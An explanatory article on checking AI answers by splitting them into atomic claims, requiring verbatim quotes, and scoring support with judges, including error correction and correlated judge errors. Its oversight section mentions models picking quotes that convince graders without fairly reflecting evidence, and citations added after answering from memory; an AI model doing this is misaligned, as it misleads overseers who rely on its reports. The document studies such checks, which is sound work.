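# Checking AI answers by splitting them into claims and requiring a quote for each

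## How the method works and where it came from

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that can mix true statements with false ones. Researchers call the made-up statements hallucinations. Readers can't identify them by tone, and looking up every statement in a long answer takes time. One remedy is for a person or a program to split the answer into small claims and require a word-for-word quote from a named source for each. The checker then runs a text search to confirm that the quote appears in the source, and judges whether it establishes the claim. Developers use versions of this procedure to grade and train models.

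### One answer, step by step

The following example is invented, source and all. Someone asks a chatbot about a footbridge in the town of Eldry, and the chatbot answers from one document, an engineering report by the town council:

> The Eldry footbridge opened in 1931 and is 84 metres long. It is the loveliest bridge in the county. The council closed it in March 2019 after inspectors found rust in both main cables. The repairs cost £2.1 million, and it reopened in 2021.

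Claim splitting, which most papers call decomposition, turns this text into a list of atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one checkable point and make sense alone. The opening sentence yields two, one about the year and one about the length. The words "it reopened in 2021" do not make sense alone, because "it" could be anything, so the splitter rewrites them as "The Eldry footbridge reopened in 2021", a step called decontextualization. The splitter drops the sentence about the loveliest bridge because no source could settle it. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) likewise keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place a reader needs to identify it.

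The splitter passes six claims to the next step. Even in a text this short, how it divides the sentences can affect the meaning. The word "after" in the third sentence suggests that the rust was the reason for the closure, and that suggestion is lost if the splitter puts the closure and the rust in separate claims.

| Claim | Quote that the chatbot gives | In the report? | Enough to establish the claim? |
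|---|---|---|---|
| The Eldry footbridge opened in 1931. | "the Eldry footbridge, opened to the public in 1931" | Yes | Yes |
| The Eldry footbridge is 84 metres long. | "The Eldry footbridge has a total length of 84 metres" | Yes | Yes |
| The council closed the Eldry footbridge in March 2019. | "the council closed the Eldry footbridge on 6 March 2019" | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors found rust in both main cables of the Eldry footbridge. | "inspectors found rust in the north main cable of the Eldry footbridge" | Yes | No |
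| The repairs to the Eldry footbridge cost £2.1 million. | "repairs to the Eldry footbridge cost £2.1 million" | No | Not judged |
| The Eldry footbridge reopened in 2021. | None | – | – |

The claim about the reopening fails because the chatbot gave no quote for it. Citation coverage, the share of claims with a quote or citation, is therefore five out of six.

The quote for the claim about the repair bill gives a different figure from the £1.2 million in the report, so a string comparison finds no match. This verbatim check needs only a few lines of code and no knowledge of bridges. The designer decides how strict it is. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested a procedure of this kind on answers to medical questions, accepts quotes that match character for character, differ only in capitals, minor symbols or formatting, or have an ellipsis in the middle.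 Allowing ellipses carries some risk, since the words a model leaves out of a sentence can include its conditions.

The quote for the claim about the cables is genuine and on the right subject, but it covers only one cable, and the claim is about both. Support here means that the evidence shown is enough by itself to establish the whole claim, and the person or model that decides this is the support judge. Zhang and colleagues use a language model as the judge and give it only the question, the claim and its quotes. It can grade the quotes as supporting all, some or none of the claim's points, or as conflicting with the claim. They need the partial grade because they work with whole sentences, which often make several points at once. For atomic claims, a yes or no is usually enough, and for the cable claim the answer is no.

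Real failures are similar. In one answer that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the model Claude Opus 5 recommended telling a patient about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy, to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication. The quote from the guideline included the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth-week start.

Of the six claims in the footbridge answer, five have a quote, four have a genuine quote, and three have a genuine quote that supports them. Zhang and colleagues call this sequence a claim funnel and report its last stage as a share of all claims, which is 50% here. They also report supported claims as a share of only those with a genuine quote, which gives 75% for the same answer. A published support rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which claims it excludes from the denominator.

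### From verdicts to a score

Claim precision is S/T, where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the judge accepts as supported. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this the core of an influential measure, which averages the precision of each answer over all the questions that the model did not decline. The paper also points out a weakness of precision, which is that a model scores perfectly if it states one safe fact and stops.

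A second measure, claim recall, is needed to penalise such answers. It is the share of the facts an answer should contain that actually appear in it. For an open question, nobody has the full list of those facts, so researchers choose a target count, K, and define recall at K as min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims. The usual summary score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall at K (R), or 2PR/(P + R). An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

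If an answer has 24 claims, the judge accepts 12 of them and the target K is 20, precision is 12/24 = 0.50 and recall is 12/20 = 0.60. F1@20 is then 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10, or 0.545. (The footbridge answer, with three supported claims out of six, gets the same three figures if K is 5.) A cautious answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.20, but its F1@20 is only 0.333. An ordinary average would rank the cautious answer higher, at 0.60 against 0.55. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two figures, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall.

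K is the weak point of the formula. For each subject area, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims they extracted from all the models' answers. A target of 20 is realistic, since Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used it for short biographies. But *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which applies the same measure with GPT-5 as the underlying model, describes K as the median number of supported claims, which cannot exceed the median number of extracted claims. If the target in the worked example fell from 20 to 12, recall would rise to 1 and F1@K to 0.667 without any change in the answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K because one constant for a whole dataset does not reflect how many claims a complete answer would contain. It instead reports S alongside precision. The objection seems right for mixed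 sets of questions, where a good answer may need three facts for one question and thirty for another.

The formulas also give every claim equal weight, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption. A wrong repair bill lowers the footbridge answer's score as much as a wrong length would. None of S, T or K measures relevance, and Amatya and colleagues criticise this family of scores for crediting any claim that evidence supports, even if it has no bearing on the question.

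### Three families of checks

Much published work uses only part of the full procedure, and the terms overlap. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 75% aimed to cite, 62% to attribute and 13% to quote, with some doing more than one. Three families of checks are easy to confuse because each reports a percentage of supported statements. They differ in who finds the evidence and how much of it the reader sees.

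A common standard for support, "Attributable to Identified Sources", came from Google Research in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A system's statement s is attributable to the passages P it supplies if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The listener must first be able to interpret the statement knowing only when the speaker made it. "He was 25 years old" fails that condition, and so does "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it lacks a date. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" meets it. A paragraph with Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release then makes the statement attributable, although the listener has to do a subtraction. The standard therefore permits some inference, and how much is a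 matter of judgement. It does not cover whether the source is right, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to a separate measure.

Some methods score atomic claims against evidence that the checker retrieves. One of them, FActScore, breaks a biography written by a model into atomic facts and computes the percentage that Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues scored facts instead of whole sentences because 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in their 2023 tests mixed supported and unsupported facts. Song and colleagues' VeriScore extends the approach to other subjects and takes its evidence from Google Search. Neither method requires the answer to cite anything. The resulting scores are useful for comparing models, but a reader who doubts a particular sentence still has to look it up unless the scorer passes on the evidence it found.

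Other checks start from the citations in the answer and test whether the cited source supports the sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) presents ALCE, a benchmark in which a system answers a question and cites 100-word passages. A second model, trained to decide whether one text entails another, tests whether the passages cited for each sentence, joined together, entail it. Gao and colleagues call the share of sentences that pass "citation recall". The name is misleading because the quantity is closer to claim precision, with sentences in place of claims. A citation counts as irrelevant, and lowers their "citation precision", if it does not support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence without it. The reader of such an answer knows where to look, but must still open the source and find the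 right words. This is quick in a 100-word passage, but 43% of the studies in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues cited whole documents.

The third family of methods requires an exact quote from the source. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system of the same name that browsed the web by typed commands. One command quoted an extract, which the software stored as a reference only if it found that text on the current page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which followed a few months later. GopherCite writes an answer and a supporting quote as one string, and the software can restrict the quote to wording that occurs in the source, so that false quotes don't have to be caught later. Human raters judged whether the quote supported the answer, and had to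 mark the answer as unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced. A reader can check such an answer by comparing two short texts, but doesn't see the sentences that surrounded the quote.

Three kinds of checker would give different results for the footbridge answer. Suppose the last page of the council's report gives the reopening date, 12 June 2021, and an appendix mentions rust in the south cable as well. A checker that retrieves its own evidence finds both passages and accepts both claims. One that follows citations accepts the cable claim, provided it reads the whole report, but rejects the reopening claim, which has no citation. A checker that is given only the quotes rejects both true claims, because requiring a quote tests whether a reader can confirm the answer without looking anything up.

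### Why overseers of AI want it

Such checks are also useful to AI safety researchers working on scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer may be a person without the relevant training or a smaller, cheaper model. Such an overseer can only guess whether a page of advice on blood pressure is reliable, but will usually be right about whether a quoted sentence contains the dose that a claim mentions.

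Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that breaking up a hard judgement helps as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. Nakano and colleagues argued that references meet this condition, because it is much easier to assess how well a set of sources supports a claim than whether the claim is true. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for assessing support, they argued, which makes human graders agree more often. Requiring exact quotes lets software do part of the work. Menick and colleagues describe their division of the task as "one mechanical and one human", with software guaranteeing the quote's wording while people judge whether it supports the claim.

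Small judgements still go wrong, and the errors add up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these errors together make one verdict in twenty wrong. If the errors are independent, an answer with 24 claims has a 71% chance of containing at least one wrong verdict. The procedure can therefore estimate an answer's overall reliability well and still be a poor guarantee that every claim in it is true.

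It is doubtful that the judgements of separate claims are independent. Bowkis and colleagues consider how to combine partial judgements an unsolved problem when their uncertainties share a cause. They are discussing safety assessments that rest on many related experiments, but the same difficulty applies to claim checking. Twelve supported claims from one careless report don't count as twelve separate confirmations, and a judge that misreads a certain phrase will misread it every time.

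A verbatim check removes one way of obscuring evidence, since a model can no longer alter the words of its source, but the model still chooses which words to show. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews experiments in which one adviser argued for an answer before a less informed judge. When the adviser was human, many of the judge's errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that their own procedure gave models an incentive to pick references that graders would find convincing, even where those references did not fairly reflect the evidence.

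## What a passed check proves and what it cannot prove

A claim can pass both the verbatim check and the support judge and still be false. The answer containing it can also be one-sided, and the model may never have used the quote. The table lists six separate properties, and its last column shows how each can fail in the footbridge answer even when the ones above it hold.

| Property | Step that tests it | How it can fail |
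|---|---|---|
| The quote exists. | Verbatim check | The chatbot makes up a sentence. |
| It comes from the named source. | Verbatim check, if it searches only that source | The sentence is from a local newspaper, but the chatbot attributes it to the council's report. |
| It supports the claim. | Support judge | The quote mentions rust in one cable, and the claim is about both. |
| The claim is true. | None | The report says 84 metres because of a typing error, and the bridge is 48 metres long. |
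| The answer is complete. | Claim recall, roughly | Every claim is true, but the answer omits the weight limit that the council imposed on reopening. |
| The model relied on the quote. | None | The model remembered the opening year from its training and looked for a quote afterwards. |

The verbatim check is the most dependable step. It takes a fraction of a second, gives the same result every time, and errs only when a poor scan garbles the text or the matching rules are too loose or too strict. Its main loophole is very short quotes. For example, "in 1931" appears in many documents, so finding those words in a source doesn't support a claim about when a bridge was built.

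An exact quote can also misrepresent its source. Suppose the report reads, "Many residents believe that the Eldry footbridge opened in 1931, but the council's records give 1913." A chatbot can quote the six words from "the Eldry" to "1931", and a judge who sees only the quote will accept it. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, surveyed 121 works on logic, program verification and related techniques. They point out that cutting the qualifying sentence from a genuine quotation leaves the quotation intact and changes only its relation to the context. A test that checks only the quotation therefore cannot detect the change.

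A claim can be false even though a source supports it, because the source may be wrong, and it can be true even though the source doesn't mention it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) acknowledges the second problem in its own measure, which compares claims with Wikipedia pages that may lack things the model correctly learned elsewhere. Even a benchmark that labels claims true or false relies on a particular date and a list of accepted sources. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) specify both for 1,913 claims from answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and argue that a fact-checker's score depends on such choices.

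Requiring a quote for every claim doesn't ensure that an answer is complete, because it checks only the claims the answer contains. The worst omission is counter-evidence that the system never retrieved. Kekatos and colleagues propose that a system guarantee only that it considered every relevant document in a declared collection up to a declared date. They think nobody can establish completeness over the open web.

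Comparing a claim with its quote cannot show whether the model relied on the source, because reliance is about what caused the model to make the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers "Berlin" from memory when asked for the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. The paper calls such a citation correct but unfaithful, and up to 57% of citations in its experiments fell into that class. The difference can be ignored when checking a single claim, but it matters to anyone who hopes to infer from good citations that the model reads its sources and will do so on the next question.

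### How splitting can change the meaning

Checkers usually combine the verdicts on atomic claims with a simple rule. In the prompts of *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, a text counts as supported if the document establishes every atomic claim, and otherwise as unsupported.

If each claim follows from the text, one failed claim is enough to reject the text, because evidence that establishes the text also establishes everything it implies. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) use this fact in *NLI under the Microscope* to test whether models' judgements are consistent. Accepting a text because every claim passes is sound only if the claims together imply the text.

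A sentence that joins two claims with "and" is usually true if both claims are true, as in "The bridge opened in 1931 and is 84 metres long". A "because" sentence can be false even when both its clauses are true. Schnieder (2011), in *A Logic for 'Because'*, compares "JFK died because he was shot" with "JFK died because Chernobyl exploded". All the clauses are true, but the sentence about Chernobyl is false. A "because" sentence implies both its clauses, so splitting a true one produces no false claims and loses only the link between them. *Because as a two place operator*, a LibreTexts textbook section, defines such a sentence as true if and only if both clauses are true and the truth of one causes the truth of the other. The causal condition therefore needs its own claim and quote. For the footbridge, that claim would be "The council closed the Eldry footbridge because of the rust".

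Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the order of events, which is sometimes implied without a word such as "before". *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers infer that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had decided a week before the fight, both atomic claims would still pass.

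Conditionals are worse, because splitting them creates assertions that nobody made. "If the wind exceeds 60 km/h, the council closes the bridge" does not imply that the wind exceeds 60 km/h or that the bridge is closed. If a splitter produces those two claims and the judge rejects them, the rejections have no bearing on the original sentence. Philosophers also disagree about whether the truth of "if A, B" depends only on the truth of A and of B, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Indicative Conditionals*. One of its examples is "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", said to someone who then leaves the wire alone. If only the truth of the parts matters, the remark is true simply because nobody touched the wire. On the rival view, its truth depends on things like whether the wire was live, which a fact-checker would surely want a source for. It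 is therefore safer to keep a conditional whole.

Quantifiers and comparisons often don't belong to any single atomic claim. Twelve supported claims about twelve rusty bridges do not establish that most of a county's bridges are rusty, unless another claim gives the total. A rigid claim format loses this kind of information systematically. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a system that must express every sentence using 28 fixed relations. It can't distinguish "since 1953" from "in 1953", has no relation for "taller than" or "most of", and loses the structure of "X believes that Y". Ordinary sentences can express all of these, so a splitter that writes sentences is more likely to keep them.

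However, when a claim keeps its qualifications, one wrong qualification can make the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses this example: "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." One existing splitter separates the figure from its date and its exclusion, so a checker may compare it with a figure for another year or territory. Song and colleagues' VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim fail even if the population is correct. TriQua stores the core fact with a list of qualifiers attached, and its judge marks which part is wrong.

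Other designers try to record the links between claims before splitting the sentence. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the splitting prompt has the model first list causal, temporal, comparative and other relationships in the sentence. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), the splitter also outputs a logical formula that joins the claims and, where relevant, a list of causal connections. These precautions are sensible, but a model still has to identify the links correctly, and someone still has to check them against evidence.

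Kekatos and colleagues surveyed work up to 31 August 2026 and found no soundness criterion, meaning no stated condition under which dividing a claim into atoms preserves its truth. They note that one may exist outside their collection. As a first step, they suggest stating the condition in natural logic, a system that reasons directly over the wording of sentences, and testing existing splitters against it. They also warn that when a program translates a sentence into logic, a proof applies only to the resulting formula, which may differ from what the person wrote. Splitting carries the same risk, because a verdict applies to the splitter's version of a claim, which may differ from the original.

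One precaution is to judge the original sentence as well as its parts. Srikanth and Rudinger tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 1,000 pairs of short sentences. All six did worse when the researchers derived the overall verdict from the verdicts on the parts than when the models judged the whole sentence directly; GPT-4o fell from 88.5% to 81.9%. Faulty splits and harder sub-questions may both have contributed to the drop, and the models are now outdated.

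### Logically sound and still misleading

Even if someone solved the splitting problem, a sentence could follow from true premises and still leave the reader with a false belief. Chan and colleagues start from the premise "Tariffs for France will go up 10%". It logically implies "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", because "A or B" is true whenever A is. But a reader of the second sentence will think tariffs for other countries might rise, which nothing in the premise suggests.

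The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher H. P. Grice. A speaker who knows that John is in the pub tells someone who asks, "He is either in the pub or in the library." The statement is true, but a listener assumes the speaker knows nothing more precise.

Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list what readers would probably infer from a claim, check those inferences too, and lower the claim's score for each one that the premises don't support. Their method would penalise the tariff sentence for the inference about other countries. It relies on the model's guesses about readers, and they acknowledge that the model may invent inferences or introduce social prejudices. They reject the simpler idea of requiring claims to pass a second test as well as logical soundness, because people reasonably accept many inferences that formal logic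 doesn't justify. Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on formal methods. They note that even a split that preserved a sentence's truth might not preserve what the sentence suggests.

### What the judge's errors do to the score

The support judge also makes mistakes, whose effect can be calculated. If an answer has 30 claims, 3 of them false, and the judge accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, then on average it accepts 25.65 of the 27 true claims and 0.6 of the 3 false ones, or 26.25 in all. The same calculation works if "false" means "unsupported".

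The judge accepts an average of 26.25 of the 30 claims, so measured claim precision is 87.5%, although 90% of the claims are true. A developer could truthfully advertise that 97.7% of the accepted claims (25.65 of 26.25) are true. But a doctor who needs an answer with no errors should care about the chance that the judge catches all three false claims, which is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

Let θ be the true share of correct claims, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts a true claim, and q₀ the probability that it rejects a false one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the expected score p as

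p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

which here is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.875. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the score is too high when θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above it. For this judge the switch comes at 0.20/0.25, or 80%. A model with 60% true claims would score 65%, so the real gap of 30 points between it and the model in the example would shrink to 22.5.

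Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example this is 0.675/0.75, which recovers the 90%. The correction adjusts an average but does not identify which accepted claims are false. It is also too noisy for a single answer. Even with known error rates and independent errors, the number of accepted claims out of 30 has a standard deviation of about 1.3, which corresponds to 6 points of corrected precision.

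Researchers have to estimate q₀ and q₁ from claims that people have labelled. With 50 true and 50 false labelled claims, and a test set large enough to make its own sampling error negligible, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 7 points either side of the 90%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from q₁ because most of the claims are true, so labelling more true claims would reduce it most. With small samples, the interval can be too wide to show whether two groups differ. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced a difference between two groups from 11.3 points to 3.2, but with 48 labelled examples per group the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7.

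*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when a judge accepts true and false claims at nearly the same rate, because the denominator approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI agents that handle transactions, reports a batch in which the judge flagged no failures. The formula gives no usable estimate for that batch, and only human labels can show how many failures there were.

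The correction also assumes that error rates measured on one set of claims hold for another. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of true claims changes, which is useful when comparing models of different quality. However, it gives wrong results when the false claims become more or less convincing. If the judge accepts 40% of a new model's false claims, the measured score rises to 89.5%, and a correction based on the old rate of 20% raises it to 92.7%. The new model appears more accurate, although 10% of its claims are still false.

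### When the errors are correlated

The 51% chance of catching all three false claims assumes that the judge catches or misses each one independently. Suppose instead that all three repeat one misreading of a table, so the judge catches either all of them or none. It then has an 80% chance of catching all three and a 20% chance of missing all three, up from 0.8% with independent errors. Measured precision still averages 87.5%, so the average alone does not show the difference.

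Correlation also reduces the information in a set of verdicts. A set of n verdicts with an average correlation of ρ carries about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 30 verdicts in the example are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, so an error bar calculated as if all 30 were independent will be far too narrow.

Adding more AI judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is similar to judging whether a quote supports a claim. On 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9%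 of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Judging quotes for simple claims should be easier, since people disagreed about many of these pairs and each model got roughly a third of them wrong.

Newer models make fewer errors but share more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three. The effective number of independent judges therefore indicates how much confidence to place in a panel's agreement,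 but it is a poor guide to choosing a panel.

If a claim had to pass both the judge in the worked example and a second judge with the same error rates, the share of false claims accepted would fall from 20% to 4%, provided the judges' errors were independent. If their acceptances of false claims had the 0.39 correlation that Kohli measured, the share would be 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10%. That is still about half as many false claims as one judge would accept, but the two judges together would reject more true ones.

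### What failed checks are good for

The same arithmetic is the best argument for the method. The judge in the example rejects 3.75 of the 30 claims on average, and 2.4 of those are false. A rejected claim is therefore false 64% of the time, compared with 10% for a claim picked at random. Someone who rechecks only the rejected claims reads about four instead of 30. If they restore the true ones and delete the false ones, the answer keeps 27.6 claims on average, of which 0.6 (2.2%) are false. Correlated errors do not change these averages, but they make the results vary more between answers.

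Rechecking a failed claim is a small task because the answer's author and its critic have only one narrow question to settle, usually by reading two lines or searching the report. If the whole footbridge answer were judged "unreliable", they would be arguing about four sentences and a report.

Kekatos and colleagues complain that automated fact-checkers generally give a verdict without saying, in a form others can independently check, which document settled the question. The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires signatories to give sources in enough detail for readers to replicate the check. A claim stored with its quote, source and verdict comes close to meeting that requirement, because a second person can repeat any one judgement without rerunning the whole system.

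## How well automatic claim scores agree with human checkers

To correct a score for the support judge's mistakes, researchers need to know how often the judge accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones. They can measure these rates only on claims that people have labelled. Most of the systems they have tested also extract the claims and search for evidence, so a wrong verdict can come from a garbled claim or a poor search as well as from the judge's own error.

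### Three systems from 2023 and 2024

FActScore, from 2023, has the fewest steps. A language model reads an answer one sentence at a time and lists the facts in each. The program finds Wikipedia passages for every fact, and a model decides whether they support it. Min and colleagues compared its scores with scores based on human labels, using biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. The best version came within 2 percentage points of the human-based scores. These scores are averages, so a program that wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others can still get the average right.

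Wei and colleagues at Google introduced SAFE in 2024, in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, to score answers on any subject. After extraction, a model rewrites each claim to make sense alone and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. It then writes a series of Google queries, choosing each based on the earlier results, and gives a verdict. SAFE's verdicts matched 72% of about 16,000 human labels that Min and colleagues had collected. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. Min's labellers had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web, so some of their apparent mistakes may be due to facts missing from Wikipedia.

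VeriScore, also from 2024, omits SAFE's rewriting step and relevance check. The model is given the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it can write self-contained claims straight away, and it is instructed to skip opinions, advice and hypotheticals. Song and colleagues preferred this verifiability filter because SAFE's relevance check discarded many claims that a source could settle. Each claim is then used as a search query, and the judge assesses the claim against the results. Human raters found VeriScore's claims more sensible than those of competing methods across eight kinds of writing task, which supports its extraction method but doesn't show whether its verdicts are accurate.

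Extraction needs checking because it can produce faulty claims and miss others. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examined the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer about kinds of knowledge and found fault with 39. One of them, "The implications are significant", is too vague for any source to confirm or refute. SAFE also extracted the claims that a priori knowledge is justified by reason and that it is justified by logic, then extracted both again from later sentences in slightly different words. Its relevance check deleted the claim that a priori knowledge is independent of experience, which is the definition of the term. One answer is a small sample, but the repetition has an obvious cause, since an extractor that processes one sentence at a time can't check for claims it has already listed. A model that reviewed VeriScore's output found missing claims equal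 to between 10% and 19% of those VeriScore had extracted, depending on which model wrote the answer.

### FaStfact and the labels behind it

Wan and colleagues' own system, FaStfact, extracts claims from long stretches of text, up to a whole answer. In the same pass, the model labels each claim from memory, and FaStfact skips the search if the label's probability is high enough. For the remaining claims, it downloads whole web pages and selects the relevant passages. These pages average about 7,000 words, compared with 24 for the search snippets that VeriScore's judge reads.

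This difference changed the verdict on the claim "The global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015." VeriScore's snippets gave growth figures for scattered years, and its judge found the evidence insufficient. FaStfact retrieved a table showing that yearly sales rose from 297 million phones to 1,424 million, or about 37% a year, and correctly rejected the claim.

Ten annotators checked FaStfact's claims and verdicts for 400 answers. In an average answer, they left 14.8 claims unchanged, removed 1.2, reworded 0.9 and added 2.2. They agreed with 92.9% of the verdicts, counting only whether a claim was supported, unsupported or irrelevant. FaStfact gave the answers an overall score of 0.780, close to the annotators' 0.792, while VeriScore gave 0.899 and SAFE 0.960.

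The overall scores match closely partly by luck, because two opposite errors largely cancel. FaStfact scored biographies higher than the annotators did (0.677 versus 0.522), but scored a set of open questions, advice and essays lower (0.774 versus 0.889).

The score itself is also unusual. Wan and colleagues replace the fixed target K with K′, the number of claims that annotators find in that particular answer, and define recall as

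R = 2/(1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

where S is the number of supported claims and γ controls how fast recall falls as S moves away from K′. A system that lists the same fact five times now loses marks, as does one that misses facts. But because K′ comes from the answer, an answer that states one true fact and stops gets full marks, which is the very weakness that recall was meant to fix. The formula is better suited to grading extractors than to grading answers.

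The annotators also started from FaStfact's list of claims and, for many claims, its evidence. People who correct a draft tend to keep parts they wouldn't have written themselves, so the labels are probably biased towards FaStfact.

### Retests in 2026

Even so, FaStfact did poorly when another group reused its labels. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) traced the labelled claims back to their original sentences and compared systems by balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of supported sentences that a system accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On 2,468 sentences covered by three systems, VeriScore scored 74.4%, FaStfact scored 65.1%, and the group's own ElementCheck, which breaks up only complicated sentences, scored 73.8%. SAFE scored between 53% and 59% on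 five sets of questions, each tested separately.

A stripped-down version of ElementCheck that ran one search per sentence was 79.3% accurate but caught only 16.1% of the unsupported sentences. Accuracy alone would have hidden this weakness, because most sentences in the test were supported and a system could score well by accepting nearly everything. A second search, aimed at whatever the first had left undecided, raised the share of unsupported sentences caught to 52.0%.

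Wang and colleagues also tried passages from whole web pages in place of snippets, as FaStfact does. The share caught fell to 8.9% with one search and 41.4% with two. They suspect that the extra text distracts the judge. Longer evidence helped with the smartphone claim, but these results suggest that it doesn't always help, at least with a small model.

The best search-based system in the 2026 comparisons is EAVer, from September. A single model lists the claims in an answer, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges that group from memory. Otherwise, it searches and writes a short note of what it found, which it can reuse for later claims. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*EAVer*, 2026) trained the model on 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model that was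 given the correct labels.

Zheng and colleagues tested EAVer and the older systems on 6,954 of the claims that Wan's annotators had labelled. The older systems ran on GPT-4.1, and EAVer ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Macro-F1 in the table averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The last column compares each system's list of claims with the annotators' list.

| System | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 | Match with human claim list (F1) |
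|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 47.4% | 64.6 | 31.0 |
| SAFE | 65.6% | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 60.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no search | 89.7% | 54.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42.1% | 72.2 | 65.3 |
| EAVer | 35.9% | 74.1 | 74.2 |

EAVer is a clear improvement, but it still accepts more than a third of unsupported claims. The judge in the earlier worked example accepted 20% of them and had a 51% chance of catching all three false claims in an answer. At EAVer's rate, that chance would be about 26%, again assuming independent errors.

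Claude Opus 4.8 did better from memory than FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore did with Google. The older systems' poor results are therefore partly due to the age of their underlying model, and Zheng and colleagues did not rerun them on a newer one. The last column can also understate a system's quality. The program paired claims by similar wording, so a system that split answers more finely than the annotators did scored badly even if each of its claims was sound. Verdicts counted only for paired claims, so each system was judged on a slightly different set.

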